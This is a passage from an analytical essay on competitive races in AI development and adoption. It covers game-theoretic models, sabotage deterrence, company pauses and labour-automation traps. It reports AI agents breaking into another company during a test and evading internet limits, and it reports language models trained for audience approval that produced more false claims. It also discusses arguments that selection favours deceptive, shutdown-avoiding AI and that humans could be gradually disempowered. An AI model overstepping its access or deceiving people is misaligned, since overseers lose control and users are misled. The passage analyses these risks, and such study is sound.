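More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. The result about information holds only in part. Two states that don't know even their own capabilities are never worse off than two that do. But letting them see each other's capabilities raises the risk only when *m* is high. In one example with fairly high enmity, the threshold is about *m* = 6, at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. In less decisive races, openness lowers the risk, because states compete less when they find that their capabilities are far apart.

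Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Such cases show that a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it.

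In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter too, perhaps because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. If the two sides affect the risk equally and *e* is 1, ignorant states choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions counted (unless they would have been completely safe anyway). Each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only half the protection. This version seems to fit AI better than the original, because a company can do harm with a system that isn't the most advanced.

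In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe look at races that unfold over time, in which a state can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. But a lagging state that is very hostile and nearly as capable as the leader will cut corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up.

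A simple example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Count winning as 0, losing as −*e* and a disaster as −1. If the laggard gambles, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses. Gambling is better when *e* is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, gambling is better when *e* is above 0.4. If the chance of winning is only 5% and the chance of disaster is unchanged, *e* has to be above 0.8.

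The same paper finds that safety research can be partly or wholly self-defeating. In an invented example, a state uses a weak system with a 5% risk of disaster because the powerful version has a 40% risk. Researchers then cut the 40% risk to 15%, and the state decides that the powerful version is safe enough to use. The state's risk has tripled even though the technology has become safer. Further safety improvements would reduce the risk, since the state is already using the powerful version.

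### The case for winning

We can't learn from any of these models what *e* is for the United States and China, or whether either government would prefer that nobody had advanced AI. People disagree mostly about those payoffs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in 2024 that the first state with a superintelligence would completely dominate the others. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote that year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A commission that advises the US Congress recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disagrees with all this but presents the argument fairly. According to the argument, China will build superintelligence if it can, so American restraint would only hand the lead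 to an authoritarian state.

The formula for a leader's safety, Δ/*e*, supports this view in one respect. A developer with a large lead can use some of it to take precautions. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance. So a careful leader who stops work without using the time to make its AI safer could make everybody less safe by letting a rival close the gap.

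People who hold this view may prefer a world in which democracies have superintelligence to one in which nobody does. They would then see an agreement that stopped everyone as a loss, so they need not think the race is a trap. The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that the winner would stay in control of its AI, because if it lost control, it would hardly matter which country had built the AI.

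### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race for the sake of argument, assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They then ask what such governments would do.

A nuclear power that saw its rival close to such an advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the Americans had got, or thought it could still win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. It is unlikely to be unaware of American progress, because a project that size needs enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. If China thought it could still win, the race would be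 very close, and the United States would have no lead that allowed it to slow down for safety. Spying creates a similar difficulty, since China could keep up if it stole the American work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

Even without a war, the winner could lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. A state can gain a lead that no other state can match in time only if its AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it.

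Finally, whoever controlled the machine would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. A president or company director might no longer need anyone's consent, so winning could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with these payoffs, given here with A's first:

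| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that B races. Holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, so A should hold back as long as *p* is below 8/9. Even if A were 80% sure that B was cheating, it would do better to hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

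That conclusion depends on the invented payoffs, and another example in their paper supports building. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would be better only if the chance of Chinese development were below 10%, so the inspections would have to be very good. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the example leaves out war. If the race also brought a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of racing would be 23.5%, and holding back would be better even with a 20% chance that China builds a superintelligence.

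The argument works if the dangers of racing are large enough, but nobody has measured them. It also assumes that governments want only security. A government that wanted to rule its neighbours might prefer to race even if it were certain its rival wouldn't, and then the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

The proposed agreement would cover only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because inspectors can hardly tell military from civilian uses, and trying to do so would expose too many secrets. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres. They acknowledge that it would be harder to spot if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or use fewer chips.

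### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect that rivals would attack a project that threatened them, but they think this could keep the peace, because a state would not try to get far ahead if it expected others to wreck its project. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that has helped to prevent nuclear war.

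They describe a series of increasingly severe responses. A rival would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or software. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run the cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. The last step is a wider conflict. Burying a data centre deep underground would add years and many billions of dollars, and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

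In the two-firm example, adopting alone was worth 4 and joint restraint was worth 3. Suppose a lone racer gets only 1 if its rival wrecks the project. If the chance of this is *z*, racing alone is worth 4 − 3*z* on average, which is less than 3 if *z* is above one third. Neither side then needs to trust the other's intentions, because the risk of sabotage removes the gain from racing alone.

This is the main reason Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a voluntary halt. They point out that militaries want the abilities a halt would forbid, and argue that without inspection or the threat of force, each side would expect the other to cheat. They also reject an American bid for monopoly, since China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the Americans to finish.

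Deterrence works best when each side can see what the other has done, which is difficult with AI. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a government can't easily tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, or whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new system. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easy to hide. But sabotage won't deter a developer who thinks it was a bug, and a developer who wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

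To reduce these dangers, they recommend that governments make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect the centres. The more a stable standoff depends on such measures, the more it resembles the treaty it was supposed to replace, although the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to let inspectors in.

### What the companies did in 2026

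In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, developers would rather all hold back than all race. A company's call for everyone to slow down therefore doesn't show which game it is in. The games differ in what a company would do if it were confident that its rivals had stopped.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy resembles the leader's rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where safety depends on the size of the lead. The change fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits a stag hunt in which Anthropic expects the others to continue. Rivals can't accept the policy as an offer, because it makes a pause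 depend on Anthropic's lead rather than on whether they pause too.

OpenAI held back on its own, delaying both training and a model release. In July, a large group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did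 not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice. They are weaker evidence that companies will make sacrifices for other people's safety, because OpenAI's own systems had misbehaved and it could expect lawsuits, regulation and lost customers if they did so again. AI Impacts would therefore probably not call this a resisted temptation. As in Grace's weapons game, danger to the developer can be a reason to stop, and the pauses suggest that for some systems this danger is already large enough to affect developers' decisions.

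Much of the rest was endorsement. On 12 September Amodei, who had called for military superiority two years earlier, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and that Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* was also an endorsement. Employees' signatures don't commit a company to anything, though they can make restraint easier for managers to choose or harder to refuse.

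Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own AI models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). If he is right that each company's own interest makes it careful enough, there is no trap. Judging by models of the race, this is true only when skill matters much more than haste, or when the developers are few and don't much mind losing.

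The evaluators are the most concrete part of Amodei's proposal. Anthropic committed to accepting them regardless of what other companies did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This is a small example of one company following another's lead. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down if the other did.

Evaluators could make such a promise possible later by letting each company check whether the other is keeping it. They could do this without revealing how capable either company is, which matters because the result that information raises risk is about knowing rivals' capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar for governments, with an AI inspector that examines a site and reports only whether it complies.

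A conditional offer can also include a reward. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides keep the bargain out of self-interest, so it needs no outside enforcer. None of the companies' statements in September offered such a reward. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

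### What the governments did

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These measures concern how carefully the companies work and do not limit how fast they can develop AI.

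If the companies are in a stag hunt, an accord like this could help a little by giving each somewhat more reason to believe that the others are being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not stop a company that could gain by cheating, because nobody can legally enforce it.

Four days earlier the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. On Katzke and Futerman's view of the race between states, such a channel could be a first step towards trust, and on Hendrycks and colleagues' view it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

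It doesn't show that either government would rather stop than win. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. He may have wanted to win whatever China did, doubted that China would stop, or been bargaining. An American offer to halt the largest training runs if China did the same, with inspectors on both sides, would be much better evidence of what each government wants.

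## The pressure on firms, armies and workers to adopt AI

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, but almost any firm or army can use it. Users have different rivals from developers and usually have more modest goals. For example, a shop that replaces its sales staff with a chatbot is trying to get its costs below those of the shop next door, rather than to reach superintelligence first.

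### Firms that lay off their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that replacing workers with AI can leave the firms themselves poorer, because workers who lose their jobs have less to spend on what firms sell.

In the model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. Each firm has many positions, each with one worker doing one task, and it can give any share α of these tasks to AI. Automating a task saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The firm automates the easiest tasks first, so fitting AI into the business gets harder as it automates more. This adds a cost of ½*k*α² per position, where *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

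Each automated task also costs the industry some sales. If the wage is *w*, displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the product, the lost demand per automated task is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firms divide the industry's revenue equally, so a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost demand. Its rivals bear the rest. Compared with a world without AI, its profit per position changes by

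*s*α − ℓᾱ − ½*k*α²

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks automated across the industry. If the firm automates slightly more, it gains *s*, loses ℓ/*N* in sales and pays *k*α in extra difficulty. It stops when the gain and the costs balance, at

α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If all the firms moved together, each would feel the whole loss ℓ, and the best share for them would be (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and *k* is 1. Then *s* is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose also that displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, so each loses 0.7, and that workers spend half their income on the product. Then ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

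| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per position | Workers' income per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.697 | 0.001 | 0.51 |

A monopolist bears all of the demand lost to automation, so it automates 35% of tasks. Ten firms would choose the same level if they could make a binding agreement. When they compete instead, they automate nearly twice as much and keep less than a fifth of the possible gain.

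Suppose the ten firms agree to stop at 0.35. A firm that secretly goes to 0.665 raises its gain from 0.061 to 0.111, while the gain of each of the other nine falls to 0.050. If one firm keeps its word and the other nine cheat, that firm ends up 0.038 worse off than if AI had never existed. So the model satisfies the second premise, that rivals must follow or lose.

It only partly satisfies the third. Even when all ten firms automate 66.5% of their tasks, each still earns slightly more than it would without AI. The owners would sign a pact to use less AI, but not to give it up. They would earn less than they would without AI only if ℓ were above about 0.37, which in this example means displaced workers recover less than about 26% of their pay. The workers are worse off in either case.

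The trap is starker if AI takes no effort to install (*k* = 0). Suppose AI costs 0.6 per task and displaced workers recover none of their lost income. Each automated task saves a firm 0.4 but reduces demand across the industry by 0.5, of which the firm bears only 0.05. All ten firms therefore replace every worker, and each ends up 0.1 per position poorer than if none had. This happens with mediocre AI, which is cheap enough to replace people but saves less than the industry loses in demand.

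Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure to automate. If AI can do more work per task than a person, each firm also hopes to take customers from the others by producing more. When all of them try this, their market shares stay the same, but they automate even more than they would with less capable AI.

### Why a promise wouldn't stop them

Every firm in the model knows exactly how layoffs will affect sales, but it automates anyway because its best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A firm that fully believed its rivals' promises to hold back would still automate 66.5% of its tasks, whereas in a stag hunt the same promises would have led it to hold back too.

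An agreement among some of the firms reduces automation a little. If *M* of the *N* firms choose together, they each automate a share (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k* of their tasks. If five out of ten firms agreed, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks, while the other five would still automate 66.5%.

Repeated dealings would help less here than in Ricón's argument about patient firms. A company can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, so it may not notice cheating for years. Even if it noticed, retaliating wouldn't bring back the lost customers, because a rival that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its business around AI is unlikely to reverse course.

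Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task, or 0.315 in the example. The tax charges a firm for the demand it destroys at other firms, and lowers the share of tasks it automates to 35%. A tax on profits wouldn't change the firm's best choice, because it takes the same proportion of whatever the firm earns. A universal basic income would protect people from poverty but wouldn't change the firm's choice either. Retraining and wage insurance would reduce the problem by raising the share of lost income that workers recover.

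### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend heavily on that share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan as evidence that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses. But the experienced American workers in that study lost about a quarter of their earnings in the long run, compared with the 70% in the example. If workers recover three quarters of their pay, ℓ falls to 0.125. Ten firms then automate about 69% of their tasks when 57.5% would be best, and they give up only about 4% of the possible gain. Workers displaced by AI might do worse than those in the study, since many more of them could be looking for jobs at once. If they found better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little instead of too much.

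The model is also weak because it covers only one industry. Few people spend half their income on the product of the industry that employed them. If call-centre workers spend 2% of their income on services that use call centres, ℓ is only 0.014, and ten firms automate 69.9% when 68.6% would be best. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the harm, because layoffs in each industry reduce spending in all the others. That is fair, but the problem then becomes a shortage of spending in the whole economy, for which economists have standard remedies, such as lower interest rates and tax cuts. The model leaves these remedies out.

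It also treats the cost of AI as money that disappears, although the money pays people who build data centres and supply electricity. (The British blog Tax Research UK's *AI automation will not be our salvation* (2026) discusses the paper alongside the cost of AI investment.) The gap narrows if owners spend some of their extra profit on the product. If owners spent half their profits this way in the example with ten firms, the firms would automate 63.6% of tasks instead of 66.5%, so the gap would still be large.

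The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have long argued that two things protect workers from automation: the new kinds of work it creates, and falling wages, which make people cheaper relative to machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add falling wages to their model and find that this reduces excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. New work is harder to include in a one-period model because it usually takes years to appear.

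Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a loss. In the basic model, the firms produce as much after the layoffs as before, and the price falls until everything sells, so part of what the owners lose goes to the remaining customers, who get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their totals, which are in money, understate what people gain when AI increases output. The totals also understate people's gains to some extent when output doesn't increase.

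The model implies that if firms are in this trap, profits should fall in industries with mass layoffs. An ordinary cost-saving technology would usually raise profits, at least for a while. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough to test this, and they claim to have found a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

### Processes that run on whoever is available

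In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, imagines a broader version of the worry, in which companies let AI take over more and more of their management. A manager who insists on reading every contract holds up orders, so customers go to a faster supplier, and his company either replaces him or shrinks. Eventually the automated companies trade mainly with each other. People can no longer follow what these companies do or tell whether it benefits them, and over time the companies use up resources people need to live.

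Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic", because it doesn't depend on who carries it out. If one person or machine refuses, another takes over. He concludes that making every AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because in his story each system does what its company wants, just as each pump on the lake did what its fish farmer wanted.

An obvious objection to this story is that AI systems that really served their owners could warn them well before the air or water ran out, and the owners could then ask for laws to prevent it. Critch could answer that a warning is useless to an owner who can't stop his competitors. That is true of a single owner, but all the owners together could act on the warning, unless the automated economy has also made governments too weak or too slow to respond.

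Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection also applies to AI systems. Selection needs variation, some form of inheritance, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy what sells. Hendrycks expects systems that help their users win, including by deception, to spread first, followed by systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding being switched off.

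Selection could work much faster on software than on societies. A practice with a 10% advantage needs 48 generations to grow from 1% to half of a population. That would take 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but only four years if firms replaced their AI systems every month.

Dog breeding may be a better comparison than evolution in the wild, though, since people choose which AI systems to keep. A firm has good reason to reject a system that lies to it or resists being turned off. But breeders choose traits that suit themselves, which may not suit their neighbours, and a salesman might be happy with a system that lies to his customers.

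### Training AI to win customers

El and Zou (2025) tested that possibility in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had each of two small language models (programs that generate text), Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stick to the facts.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another AI system, GPT-4o-mini, played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a second form of training, it also learnt to predict the comments. They tested the trained models on about a thousand new items for each task, and a third AI system checked the results for false claims and other harmful content.

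The table gives results for the second form of training. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Model and job | Wins | Type of falsehood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
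| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common. Of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media became less common.

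The percentage increases sound more dramatic than the counts. A 14% rise in misrepresentation for Llama means about 26 misleading pitches in a thousand instead of 23. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in a thousand to 13, and its sales hardly improved. The abstract also combines results from different runs. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deception came from different forms of training, and its figures for votes and election disinformation came from different models. The clearest result is the near-tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media, where the gain and the harm came from the same run.

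A simulated audience's preferences may differ from real people's, so El and Zou checked one result with human participants. Shown pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, very close to the simulated figure. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that the false claims were the reason. Nobody bought the product, so the test also didn't measure whether buyers would leave bad reviews after finding out it wasn't silicone.

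When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by their life stories, the models still learnt to win. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The kind of deception that training produces therefore seems to depend on the audience.

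If one seller trains his model, he wins about 56% of customers from a rival who hasn't. If both train theirs, they should split the customers evenly again, but the customers will have read more false claims. Robert Frank described this kind of positional arms race. The experiment doesn't show that sellers would regret training their models, because it doesn't include what the training costs or what happens to a seller whom customers catch lying. American law already forbids deceptive advertising. OpenAI also imposed a restraint, refusing to let El and Zou train its model on election material, though they met no such limit for sales or social media.

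### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. He might be right, but he did not cite pressure from competitors as his reason for the cuts. Executives may also prefer to credit AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as overhiring.

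Most American firms do not seem to be under irresistible pressure to adopt AI, since US Census Bureau surveys have found that most don't use it. Many companies in the US and abroad have also seen little return so far. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025*, only 39% of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's profits.

Firms that adopt a technology without profiting from it could be in a race that cancels out their gains. They could also be following a fashion, or investing in something that takes years to pay off. The McKinsey figure fits all three explanations.

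A better test would measure whether firms with more competitors adopt AI sooner, as Milner and Solstad did for countries and earlier technologies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li, Huang and Shi as evidence that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But elsewhere in their paper, they say it found that firms invest in AI after the press has exposed their labour problems, which is pressure from journalists rather than rivals.

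Some evidence suggests that AI is harming young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. But in the layoff model, lost demand becomes a serious problem only when displacement is widespread, and a decline in one age group is far more limited.

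Workers often have less choice about AI than their employers do. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that they would have to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire anyone. He also said that their use of AI would count in performance reviews. Meta announced similar reviews for 2026. An employee who refuses to use AI may lose his bonus or his job even if AI doesn't make him more productive. Like the supplier who has to send invoices in a customer's preferred format, he is under pressure from someone with power over him. Workers would instead be trapping one another if they competed for a fixed number of promotions and each used AI to try to outdo his colleagues, because they would all work faster and the same number would be promoted.

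Dasdan thinks competition among firms explains why workers rarely get the benefit of new technology as free time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Output per hour has since grown about eightfold, but most full-time employees still work more than 30 hours a week. In Dasdan's account, a firm that used the gain to shorten hours would lose to a rival that used it to produce more.

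His own figures suggest competition alone doesn't determine working hours. Annual hours in industrial countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, even though firms competed throughout. Most of the fall came before the 1970s. He also cites research that attributes Europe's shorter hours mainly to labour regulations. A legal limit on hours works like the fine on the lake because it binds a firm's rivals too. Many workers may also have preferred higher pay to more free time, in which case they weren't trapped.

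### Slow adoption and ordinary regulation

The strongest opponents of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that AI may eventually be as important as electricity, but argues that it will likewise take decades to change the economy. The paper rejects technological determinism, arguing that people will decide how AI changes the economy.

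"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three steps: inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people and organisations to use it. The last step is slow, and a jump in what AI can do affects only the first. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI (which produces text or images), but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

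Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Institutions can also be slow for worse reasons. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter in which Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment. They add that such delays would continue even if AI improved very quickly, so the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against their view.

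If they are right that adoption will be slow, the layoff trap is less serious, because displaced workers have longer to find other jobs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* confirms that their case about jobs rests on slow adoption. But slow change can still trap people, as it did when farming spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that races between firms to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, and list steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation as examples. They argue that regulation ended each race by making companies pay for the harm they had caused. Their best modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving business after neglecting safety.

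When a self-driving car hits someone, there is little doubt about which company built it. The harm from social media is much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition between social media companies has gone badly. TikTok pushed its rivals towards algorithmic feeds, and regulators were slow to respond. The harm in the layoff model is also hard to trace. Nobody will sue, because shopkeepers can't tell which firm's layoffs lost them a customer.

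Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human control is also less reassuring than the rest of their essay. They expect market forces to keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. But they also say that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, usually either that person starts approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. This is close to what happens to the manager in Critch's story. Narayanan and Kapoor would have firms rely on audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which take less time. It is unclear whether those methods would be good enough, and competition gives firms an incentive to believe that they are.

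### Drones in Ukraine

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and their comparison with nuclear technology suggests a reason. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. A weapon is meant to harm someone else, whereas an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it, so governments have reason to be careful with power stations.

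Dasdan considers the war in Ukraine proof that competition overwhelms attempts to control such technology. He says both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. If anything, he understates the growth, since Ukraine aimed to make a million drones in 2024. But most of these drones had a human pilot and little or no AI, so their growing use is better evidence of the spread of cheap aircraft than of AI.

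Jamming made AI useful in small attack drones. A pilot steers the drone by radio, and the enemy can block the signal as the drone nears its target. Engineers therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch without him. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army without the software needs about five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

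In this case an opponent clearly caused the adoption. Each side jammed the other's drones and had to find a way around the other's jamming, and an army that failed to do so lost soldiers. The evidence for the second premise is much stronger here than for firms.

The third premise is more doubtful. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and has often been short of artillery shells, and drones partly make up for both shortages. It might well refuse to give up drones even if Russia had to give them up too. Russia was one of only three countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Both countries might be better off if neither had the technology, but they haven't acted as if they believe that.

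Jamming forced both armies to respond, but they could do so without AI. Both also fly drones that trail a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and sometimes snags, but it lets a person stay in control until the drone hits.

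## Whether dependence on AI could be undone

Neither army in Ukraine can safely give up AI guidance alone, but if both gave it up, they could keep flying drones with human pilots. For now, this makes AI guidance more like the Māori muskets than synthetic fertiliser.

Several writers expect people to become much more dependent on AI than this. They argue that even an agreement among all its users might not end that dependence, or that the people who wanted such an agreement would no longer have the power to get one.

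### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no machine suddenly seizes power and AI's abilities never jump sharply.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. A firm has to pay its workers, who then spend their wages as customers. A government can't wholly ignore the people who pay its taxes, fight its wars and staff its offices. A culture depends on people to think of ideas and pass them on, so one that left its members unable to feed themselves would tend to die out.

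Suppose AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work more cheaply. Competition pushes each firm to replace its staff, so people earn less in wages and matter less as customers. The government comes to rely on AI companies for taxes and on AI systems in place of clerks and soldiers, so it has less reason to please its citizens. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch.

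For example, a government might collect 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on people's work. If half the workers went on strike, it would lose 40% of its revenue. If AI then doubled its revenue to 200, with only 10 coming from taxes on work, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. The government could afford to treat its citizens better, but they would have much less power to make it do so.

Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in the others. Workers whose wages fall would normally ask the government for help, but the government would by then depend on the companies that replaced them. Voters who lose influence would normally organise, but they would have less money to do it with, and AI systems would write much of what they read. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the end point as an effective state run by AI, without democratic participation.

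Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of them need little tax from their citizens and give those citizens little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for several decades.

### Delegation under pressure

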